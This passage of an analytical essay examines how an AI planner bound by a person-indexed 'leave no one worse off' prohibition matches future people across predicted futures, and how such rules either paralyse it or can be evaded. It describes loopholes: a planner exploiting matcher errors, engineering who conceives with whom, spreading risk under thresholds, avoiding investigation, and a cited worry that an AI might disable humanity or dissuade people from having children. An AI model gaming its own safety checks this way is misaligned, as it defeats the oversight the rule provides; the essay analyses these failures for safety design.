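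A BLOG model describes how to build a possible world in steps. Guaranteed objects exist in every world, and *number statements* add a random number of others. *Origin functions* link each added object to what generated it, such as a radar blip to its source aircraft and time. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) gives a number statement in which each pair of a woman and a man has a random number of children. These children can have children too, so one statement covers every later generation.

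The objects that a number statement adds are numbered consecutively, as Milch and Russell (2012), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, explain. A child's name therefore consists of her mother, her father and a number. Ana and her partner Tom are alive at the moment of choice, so the designer can make them guaranteed objects. Suppose they have two children in each future, and M pairs people who have the same name:

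| Name | Baseline future | If the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, Tom, 1) | 80 | 40 |
| (Ana, Tom, 2) | 40 | 80 |

Child 1 seems to lose 40, so the prohibition blocks the act, even though the act may have changed nothing for either child. Child 1 need not be the firstborn. Milch requires the probabilities to treat unseen objects as interchangeable, so a world with the two children's numbers swapped is equally likely. If the AI samples the two futures independently, this false harm appears in half of all cases.

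The numbering can also hide a real loss. Suppose the act lowers the elder child from 80 to 45 and raises the younger from 40 to 75. If the children's numbers happen to be swapped, M pairs 80 with 75 and 40 with 45, and the largest loss it records is 5 instead of the elder child's actual loss of 35.

Matching people by BLOG names is therefore a role rule, with a role such as "a child of Ana and Tom". When the couple has several children, the rule doesn't settle which is which. A modeller can number them by birth order, which gives nearly the same identifiers as the parent-and-birth-order scheme in disease simulators, except that the name includes both parents. If Ana has her first child with another man, Ben, that child has no match. An AI that wanted to close the newborn ward could get around the prohibition by introducing Ana to Ben before she met Tom, provided that the prohibition ignores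 unmatched people and no adult loses much.

The same language can express an origin rule, in which a person's generators are an egg and a sperm. Identical twins share both generators, so they differ only in an arbitrary number. If the model generates Tom's sperm in a batch, their numbers are also arbitrary, so sperm number 12 in one future does not correspond to any particular sperm in the other.

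BLOG's questions about identity concern a single world, so none of this is a fault in it. Milch and Russell apply it to bibliographies, where the program must work out which citations refer to the same publication. An earlier, specialized program for that task recovered between 93% and 97% of the true groups exactly. Those groups have a correct answer because each citation refers to some publication, but the designer has to choose the rule that decides whether a child of Ana's in one future is the same person as a child in another.

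### Slots without a fixed order

Some learned world models do not represent each person separately. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares its model with one that represents an image as a set of patches and another that uses a single vector for the whole scene. A designer using either of these two would need another program to find the people in its predictions before matching them.

An *object-centric* model instead turns each image into a set of vectors called slots, each of which should describe one object. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the number of slots is fixed, usually at the maximum number of objects expected plus one for the background. The slots have no set order, so a woman described by slot 2 in one frame of a video may be described by slot 5 in the next. One remedy is to start each frame's slots from those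 of the previous frame.

In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a model that handles each frame separately with SlotContrast, which links frames, on real videos. They scored how well each model's grouping of pixels matched the correct grouping, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Model | Score within single frames | Score over whole videos |
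|---|---|---|
| Each frame separately | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| SlotContrast | 41.9 | 32.1 |

Both models find objects equally well, but the first loses track of which object is which. Li and colleagues then removed the part of SlotContrast that predicts how slots will change and copied the old slots forward instead. The score over whole videos was 33.0, so the prediction had not improved it.

Their own method finds the objects again in each frame and matches the new slots to the old ones by similarity, which it treats as an assignment problem. It scored 73.7 against SlotContrast's 58.0 on one set of artificial scenes, but 30.1 against SlotContrast's 32.1 on the real videos. It cannot recover the identity of an object that passes behind something and reappears.

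These results help match people who are already alive. If both predicted futures start from the same slots, Ana can keep the same slot in both. But if the model confuses her with Bea halfway through one future, M will compare Ana with Bea. So good tracking is necessary even when the matching rule is obvious.

Ana's future child has no slot when the futures diverge. The model later assigns her a spare slot, and nothing ensures that her counterpart in the other future gets the same one. A designer could pair the slots at the end of the two futures by similarity, but the match would then depend on features that the network learned and nobody chose. This method also pairs every slot, so a child who exists in only one future would be matched with an empty slot or a different person, when she should have no match.

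### Fixed noise in a language model

A language model can predict a future by writing an account of it. At each step it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a sampler picks one at random according to these probabilities. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the sampler's random numbers as background variables in a structural causal model. They keep these numbers fixed, change a word, and let the model rewrite what follows.

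The sampler adds a random number u to the logarithm of each token's probability d and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the t that maximises log d(t) + u(t)

Suppose the model is about to name Ana's first child, and the noise is 0.2 for "Eli" and 0.3 for "Ada".

| Name | Probability in the baseline | Total | Probability if the AI acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
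| Ada | 0.4 | −0.62 | 0.5 | −0.39 |

The child is named Eli in the baseline account and Ada in the other, although the noise is the same. If the act had raised the probability of "Eli" to 0.7, the name would have stayed the same. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability, meaning that the original token remains unless some other token has become more probable relative to it. However, two accounts can both contain an "Eli" and describe different children.

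In one of their experiments, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise fixed. The new version opens with the same wording, but on the island Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, and he appears. Eamon isn't in the original, so changing a name that should have made no difference added a character to the story.

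A larger experiment started from a model's answers to 2,000 ordinary questions and made two altered versions of each. On average, altered text generated with fixed noise was closer to the original than text generated with fresh noise. The experiment measured closeness by edit distance, which counts changes to the text but doesn't measure whether the same people appear in it.

Part of the difficulty is that the noise is tied to position in the text. If the altered version has one extra token, each later token gets the noise that belonged to its neighbour. A simulator that draws from a single list of random numbers has the same problem.

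Chatzi and colleagues also generated lists of fictional people and changed their sex or race to look for bias. Each entry counts as the same person after the change because it occupies the same place in the list. Attributes written before the changed word stay fixed, and later ones can vary. Age comes before sex and occupation comes after it, so a woman rewritten as a man keeps her age but may get another job. Changing the order of the attributes would change which ones stay fixed.

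Later methods extend the idea without solving this problem. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the noise from a finished text, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this kind of inference to student writing. Different noise could have produced the same text, so one story has many altered versions, which may include different children. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), Miller, Schölkopf and Guo show that language models can infer and reuse noise in a controlled regression task, but their evidence for stories is only preliminary.

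Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that fixed noise preserves tokens rather than their meaning. In their example, a model playing a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When it meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face the lion, but fixed noise still makes option 2 more likely. They therefore carry over a chosen feature, such as caution or a person's profession. This makes the altered text more sensible, but they acknowledge that it predicts outcomes for a group rather than an individual. A nurse in the original text will tend to be a nurse in the altered text, but may not be the same person.

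*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the causal model outside the language model. A structural causal model generates a row of facts about a patient and stores the noise behind them, and the language model turns the row into a clinical note. A checker then extracts the facts from the note and requests a correction if they differ from the row. This gives the patient a more stable identity than words do. But the checker compares each note only with its own row, so two notes about the same patient could describe different childhoods and both pass.

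### The missing test

The scores for slots measure tracking within one future. The experiments with fixed noise do compare two versions of events, but they measure wording, meaning or the attributes of a listed person. No published test appears to measure whether a learned model correctly matches people not yet conceived across two futures. Such a test would need a simulator that can supply the correct pairs:

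1. The testers choose a matching rule in advance, such as "each mother's first child".
2. They run a simulated town twice from the same state, with and without an act, and record the correct pairs and the unmatched people.
3. The learned model predicts both futures and supplies its own pairs, without seeing the simulator's identifiers.
4. The testers count wrong pairs, and also the missed harms and false harms that result.

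The acts should include some that change nothing, some that delay or prevent births, and some that change who has children with whom.

The proportion of correct pairs would be a poor measure by itself. Suppose an act changes nobody's welfare, and a model matches 990 of 1,000 newborns correctly but swaps five pairs of children. If half of such swaps involve a difference in welfare of more than 10, the chance that none of the five triggers the prohibition is 1 in 32, so the prohibition would block about 97% of harmless acts of this size even though the model is 99% accurate.

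The testers should also have a planner search the learned model for high-scoring acts, and check the matcher on those acts separately. A matcher that does well on randomly chosen acts may do much worse on the ones a planner selects.

### A planner that supplies its own matches

Suppose a matcher misses the harm in 1% of harmful plans, and the errors are independent. If a planner considers 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 63%. With 1,000 plans, it is over 99.99%. If harmful plans score higher than harmless ones, the planner will choose an undetected harmful plan. This happens even when the matcher is a separate program and the planner has no information about its errors.

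The danger is greater when one network both predicts the futures and matches people across them. Suppose the network runs out of slots and drops Ana's sick child from the future in which the ward closes. The closure then looks cheaper because the plan no longer includes the child's care. The same error also lets the plan through, because the system registers no loss for a child it can't match.

Training can make such errors more common. If the network is rewarded for the plans it carries out, a change that makes its matching more lenient will let through more high-reward plans, and training will tend to reinforce that change. This can happen even if the network doesn't represent the prohibition as an obstacle.

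One precaution is to train the matcher first and then freeze it. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* does this with its slot-producing component, which learns from randomly chosen actions and stays frozen while the planner learns. Freezing the matcher would stop the planner's rewards from altering it, but the planner could still search for the matcher's errors. Random actions may also never produce the unusual situations that a capable planner can.

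A designer can also withhold the welfare predictions from the matcher and require it to record every pair before the AI calculates any losses. The matcher then cannot pair people by welfare. Auditors can see the recorded pairs, which they could not work out from accurate forecasts alone. The planner can still influence facts the matcher uses, such as who Ana's partner is.

A second matcher helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If each misses 1% of harmful plans and either can block a plan, both miss only one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 100 harmful plans gets through falls from 63% to about 1%. A second matcher also produces more false harms. But two networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Cheng and colleagues describe how language models systematically tend to replace unusual facts with typical ones. If both matchers mistake a rare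 injury to a newborn for an ordinary birth, they will miss the same plans, and the chance remains 63%.

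## The paralysis argument: when nearly every act counts as harm

Most of the failures so far let an AI harm someone without breaking the prohibition. The prohibition can also fail by forbidding too much. If an act affects enough lives, it will almost certainly leave somebody worse off, so an AI forbidden to leave anyone worse off can do hardly anything. MacAskill and Mogensen raise this difficulty for human morality. They argue that common moral views imply that we should stay still, which they consider absurd.

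### The drive to the supermarket

In their example, you drive to the supermarket for milk, and the slight delay to other traffic changes which child somebody conceives that day. That child grows up and drives too. The average American motorist has three to four road accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents involve a death, so about one motorist in a hundred will have a fatal accident. Once the effects of your drive have spread to thousands of births, some people will die young who would otherwise have lived, and others will be spared an early death.

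To get from these facts to a duty to stay at home, MacAskill and Mogensen use four further assumptions:

1. **Doing harm is worse than allowing it.** This is a standard view among non-consequentialists, who hold that more matters morally than how good the results are.
2. **Harms count for more than benefits of the same size.** Suppose you are racing to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you may not drive on, even though you would save more lives.
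3. **Benefits count about equally whether you cause them or allow them.** If you could save one person with a vial of medicine or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved.
4. **The unforeseeable effects matter most.** They far outweigh the foreseeable ones, and you have no more reason to expect harm if you drive than if you stay at home.

A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Let H be the unforeseeable harm and B the unforeseeable benefit, both of which you expect to be the same whether or not you drive. Harm that you do has weight w, harm that you allow has a smaller weight v, and the milk is worth g. Driving scores g + B − wH and staying at home scores B − vH, so driving is better only if

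g > (w − v)H

If w is 3, v is 1 and H is a hundred deaths, the milk would have to be worth two hundred deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who rolls a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar, knowing that a low roll will save someone's life and a high roll will kill someone.

### What depends on matching

The argument relies on Parfit's claim about conception, but not on any particular theory of identity. A role rule pairs Ana's first child in one future with her first child in the other, so the delayed child counts as the same person. But she still has different genes and habits, and will crash into different people. The matching rule determines which victims count as worse off. The first and third assumptions, about doing and allowing, explain why staying at home is better than driving when the expected harm is the same.

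A person-indexed prohibition contains no distinction between doing and allowing, but the inaction baseline has a similar effect. When the AI does nothing, Fₐ is identical to F₀, so everyone's loss is zero and the prohibition permits inaction however many people suffer.

The prohibition is also stricter than the moral view that MacAskill and Mogensen criticise, because no benefit to anyone else can make up for a loss greater than δ. An AI could therefore be paralysed by a single such loss among the unforeseeable effects of its acts, even if those effects were small compared with the foreseeable ones.

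### Ten thousand future children

Suppose that M pairs 10,000 future people by role, and that an act gives each of them a 0.1% chance of losing more than δ. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody loses that much is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

On average, ten people lose more than δ, and the prohibition permits the act in about one in 22,000 cases. With only 693 future people, it would still block the act half the time. For an act that affects 10,000 people to have a 99% chance of being permitted, each person's risk of losing more than δ would have to be about one in a million.

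A risk of 0.1% is also too low for an act that changes who is born. Suppose the welfare of the children each woman might have follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A child who replaces another then has about a 24% chance of being more than 10 worse off than the other would have been, possibly through genetic luck alone. With only ten such births, the chance that no pair has such a loss is about 6%.

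The result is different if the risks are linked. If there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 people lose together, the prohibition permits the act 99.9% of the time. It would nearly always block an act that causes about ten separate misfortunes, even though the average number of victims is the same.

### Victims who are already alive

The origin rule seems to offer a way out, because it counts no loss for anyone conceived after the act has changed who is conceived. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar objection, that there will soon be very few people the act can harm. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an act can harm only people who exist whether or not it is performed, whom they call "necessary".

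MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the argument is mainly about what the new people do to others. Suppose the child whose conception you delayed is driving at twenty and kills a sixty-year-old man. The man was forty when you drove to the supermarket, so he exists in both futures, and the origin rule pairs him with himself. They expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone an act affects also owes their existence to it. That estimate seems too high for a large policy, since Parfit thinks two centuries would be enough, but the prohibition applies if even one victim is alive today.

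An AI's act may change who gets hurt even before the children grow up. A change in traffic can alter within a year who has an accident, as the seat-belt rule does in Hare's example of Tess. The origin rule therefore removes most of the distant victims but doesn't make it much easier for the AI to act.

MacAskill and Mogensen also point out that many philosophers reject this comparative account of harm. They imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them if he doesn't. They think he should refuse, although the victims would be no better off if he did. An AI that compared the sale with inaction would find no loss, so the same prohibition that forbids driving to the supermarket would permit the sale.

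### Changing the baseline

One might doubt that inaction should pass automatically. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an earthquake that throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie still, you do more than allow her to die. They aren't sure what makes this case special, but they think inactivity normally counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. They also think that if the argument doesn't require you to sit still, it probably requires something only slightly less unpleasant, such as living by impulse and never planning anything.

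An AI that already runs a hospital's ventilators is in a position like the earthquake victim's. If doing nothing means sending the machines no further commands, inaction could kill the patients without breaking the prohibition. A designer could instead make the hospital's normal routine the baseline. That would stop the AI from abandoning the patients, but it would also stop it from changing the routine in any way that left one person worse off. A new rota that saved fifty lives would be prohibited if it led to one nurse having an accident on her new route home. Changing the baseline changes which act is safe to choose, but nearly any departure from the new baseline would still count as harm.

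### Counting only foreseeable harms

The philosopher James Lenman holds that we should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. This would excuse the driver, but MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no good way to say which effects are foreseeable. If an effect had to be certain to count as foreseeable, reckless acts would be permissible. If its probability only had to exceed some fixed threshold, the results would be absurd. For example, pressing a button might bring you a modest benefit and have a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If you then learned that it would kill a million people with that same probability, you would clearly need to think again, but under this rule you would still ignore the risk.

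*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) identifies the same difficulty for AI. If a system may not do anything that has a nonzero chance of causing serious harm, it cannot act at all. If it may take risks below a threshold, the threshold alone doesn't determine which of two forbidden acts it should choose when it must choose one. For example, an AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction must be able to rank extinction as worse.

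A planner could also get under a threshold by spreading the risk over more people. Suppose the AI ignores any risk to a person below 0.1%. A plan that exposes 5,000 people to a risk of 0.18% each would be prohibited. If the AI rotates the same danger among 10,000 people, each has a risk of 0.09% and the plan is allowed. The expected number of victims is nine in both versions.

The problem would be worse if the prohibition covered only harms that the AI's own model predicts. A more accurate model would predict more victims and leave the AI fewer permitted acts, so the AI would have a reason not to investigate.

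MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a harm is not excused just because it comes about through a long and obscure chain of events. They imagine a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. You know only that pressing the button will leave a woman in the front row dead. If you press it, you have killed her, however complicated the machinery is. This is a good argument, but pressing the button obviously raises the woman's risk of death, while the distant effects of the supermarket drive are as likely to save any given person as to kill her.

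### Comparing expected welfare

This difference suggests comparing each person's prospects before the act, not what eventually happens to her. The prohibition would block an act if, for some pair in M,

E[u₀(p)] − E[uₐ(q)] > δ

where E is the average over the futures that the AI thinks possible. The drive to the supermarket passes, because its distant effects don't lower anybody's expected welfare.

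Unruh (2023) defends a similar answer in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. The driver then has no special reason to stay at home. Unruh's condition doesn't excuse the risk that driving poses to pedestrians along the route, but that risk is small and ordinary.

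MacAskill and Mogensen reject a reply of this kind with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with an onboard AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong to buy or use the ambulance, even if the town chose it for its efficiency and not to have a machine do what a human driver is not permitted to do.

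The example shows that a single check at the time of purchase is too weak, because an AI could get around it by choosing a victim at random. If the AI will take everything from one of 10,000 residents, each with a welfare of 80, the expected loss is only 0.008 per person. But once the AI has drawn a name, or a pedestrian is in front of the ambulance, one person's expected welfare falls sharply. Repeating the check before each harmful step, as for contracts signed decades in advance, prevents the harm in both cases. It still permits the drive, because the driver never takes a step that is expected to hurt a particular person through its distant effects.

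### Victims who are only statistics

Repeating the check doesn't help if the AI never learns who the victims will be. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare considers whether someone who doesn't give to charity can take consolation in the thought that no person is worse off for it. An AI that compares expected welfare could similarly classify a seriously damaging act as harming no one.

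Suppose an AI runs a city of 10,000 people and considers two acts. The first reroutes traffic, which changes who will have a serious crash but leaves each resident's risk at 0.1%. The second saves money on water treatment but gives each resident a new 0.1% risk of going blind. A crash or blindness lowers a person's welfare by 50, and δ is 10. Each act leaves about ten people worse off by 50.

| What the rule limits | Rerouted traffic | Cheaper water treatment |
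|---|---|---|
| Any one person's actual loss, to 10 | Almost certain to block | Almost certain to block |
| Any one person's expected loss, to 10 | Permits (expected loss 0) | Permits (expected loss 0.05) |
| The sum of all increases in risk, to 1 | Permits (sum 0) | Blocks (sum 10) |

Comparing expected welfare removes the paralysis, but it also lets the AI blind about ten people. Lowering δ to 0.01 would block the cheaper water treatment. It would also block an act that was certain to lower everybody's welfare by 0.05, perhaps by making a queue slightly longer, because a small chance of blindness and a small inconvenience can reduce expected welfare by the same amount.

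The third rule avoids this by adding up the increases in each person's risk of a serious loss. A fall in one person's risk cannot cancel a rise in another's, so the rule still protects individuals. It also stops a planner from staying under the limit by spreading the same danger over more people. But an AI that acts on a large scale will often exceed the limit. If it moves traffic to a street where 200,000 people live or work, and raises each one's risk by 0.001%, the increases add up to 2 expected serious losses. The AI would have to leave the traffic alone, even if moving it made a million other people much safer.

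### People with almost no chance of existing

Expected welfare is harder to compare for someone who may never exist. *The Non-identity Fallacy* (Roberts 2007) discusses Parfit's example of a community that depletes resources it could have conserved for later generations. The usual argument is that depletion doesn't harm Jaime, who later exists and suffers from it, because he would almost certainly not have existed under conservation. Roberts replies that, before the choice, Jaime was about as unlikely to exist under depletion as under conservation. Since his life would have been better under conservation, Roberts concludes that depletion lowered his expected welfare and harmed him.

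Roberts illustrates the point with a lottery. An agent steals from the prize money, and the theft happens to last 20.73 seconds, which helps determine that William wins. If she hadn't stolen, he would very probably have lost. But she couldn't foresee how long the theft would take, so before she acted, stealing made the prize smaller without improving William's chance of winning it.

The same reasoning applies to the announced contract to close the newborn ward. Signing changes which children people conceive, but it doesn't make any particular child more likely to exist. Suppose each of 200 million sperm has an equal chance of fertilising Ana's egg, and the child's welfare will be 50 without the ward and 80 with it. Treating nonexistence as zero, as Roberts does, the expected loss to the child who is eventually born is

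(80 − 50) / 200,000,000 = 0.00000015

This is greater than zero, so signing the contract harms her, but it is far below any practical threshold. Greene objects to Roberts that the harm is many orders of magnitude too small to explain why depletion seems wrong.

Roberts had left open how to measure the harm. One could use expected welfare to decide whether an act harms someone, and then measure the harm by the difference between the lives she could actually have had. The loss to Ana's child would then be 30, and the prohibition would block the contract. This version also avoids counting genetic luck as harm. If an act only shuffles 10,000 conceptions, each possible child has the same chance of the same life as before, so none of them loses anything.

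The account does excuse a harmful act when it makes a person more likely to exist. Roberts accepts this for fertility treatment that causes a birth defect but also raises the chance of conception, as long as the child's life is well worth living. Suppose a clinic's AI can use a safe method that gives a particular embryo a 25% chance of becoming a child with a welfare of 80, or a riskier method that gives it a 40% chance of becoming a child with a welfare of 60. The expected welfare is 20 with the safe method and 24 with the riskier one. On this account, the riskier method harms nobody, even if it causes a birth defect. An AI that preferred the riskier method because it cost less would have a reason to look for harmful methods with high success rates.

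### Escaping through very large benefits

MacAskill and Mogensen's own answer to the paralysis argument is that you may act if you are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Southan explains in *Summary* that this answer depends on large enough benefits being able to justify some harm, and on only tireless work on the long-run future reliably producing such benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this is extremely demanding, since nearly everything you did would have to serve future generations.

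A person-indexed prohibition cannot avoid paralysis this way, because it doesn't let benefits to some people make up for losses to others. A designer could add an exception for acts that reduce the risk of extinction, but this would exempt the acts with the largest effects. An AI that sincerely overestimated how much it reduced that risk could then harm almost anyone.

The forum post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that the escape from paralysis fails even on MacAskill and Mogensen's own assumptions. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a future with astronomical amounts of suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, that added risk should rule out working to make a long future more likely. A reader of the post asks whether one could work on reducing the risk of such suffering instead. That seems a fair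 question, although this work would also change who is conceived.

The post also questions whether harms matter so much more than benefits that everyday acts are wrong. Having a child causes countless unforeseeable harms and benefits, just as delaying a stranger's conception does. Most people who accept constraints against harm don't think it is wrong to have children, so they should also reject the argument about driving. This is a reasonable objection to MacAskill and Mogensen, but it assumes that benefits can outweigh harms, so it doesn't help an AI that is prohibited from causing harm whatever the benefits.

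Another of the post's examples is more useful to a designer. You cut off a driver without knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later than it would have and unfolds differently, but you haven't harmed the victims. If the delay meant that he shot a different customer, most people still wouldn't say you had harmed her, but a prohibition based on actual losses would count her death against you. A rule based on increases in risk would not, since you had no reason to think a delay would put her in more danger.

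### Deontological AI and the argument

D'Alessandro applies the paralysis argument to AI systems that follow deontological rules, which forbid or require kinds of acts for reasons other than their overall results. He thinks Unruh's answer is correct, but worries that an AI might accept the argument anyway, because we can't rely on it to moderate its principles with common sense as people usually do.

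Such an AI might do as little as possible, but D'Alessandro expects that people would replace a system that ignored many of their requests. He also warns that if the AI aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, and expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it may decide to disable humanity first. If it is not allowed to commit any wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children. As a remedy, he considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, but he notes that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

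A person-indexed prohibition avoids part of this danger, because it restricts what the AI may do and doesn't give it the goal of minimising future violations. It would block killing or forcibly sterilising living people, since that would make them worse off. Persuasion is harder to rule out. If the prohibition uses a role rule and ignores unmatched people, the AI's other plans are more likely to pass when fewer children are born. With a 0.1% risk of loss per child, a plan passes about 0.005% of the time with 10,000 future children and about 90% of the time with 100. If the AI first persuades everyone to have no children, and they don't regret it, no future child can lose anything and the plan only has to avoid harming people already alive.
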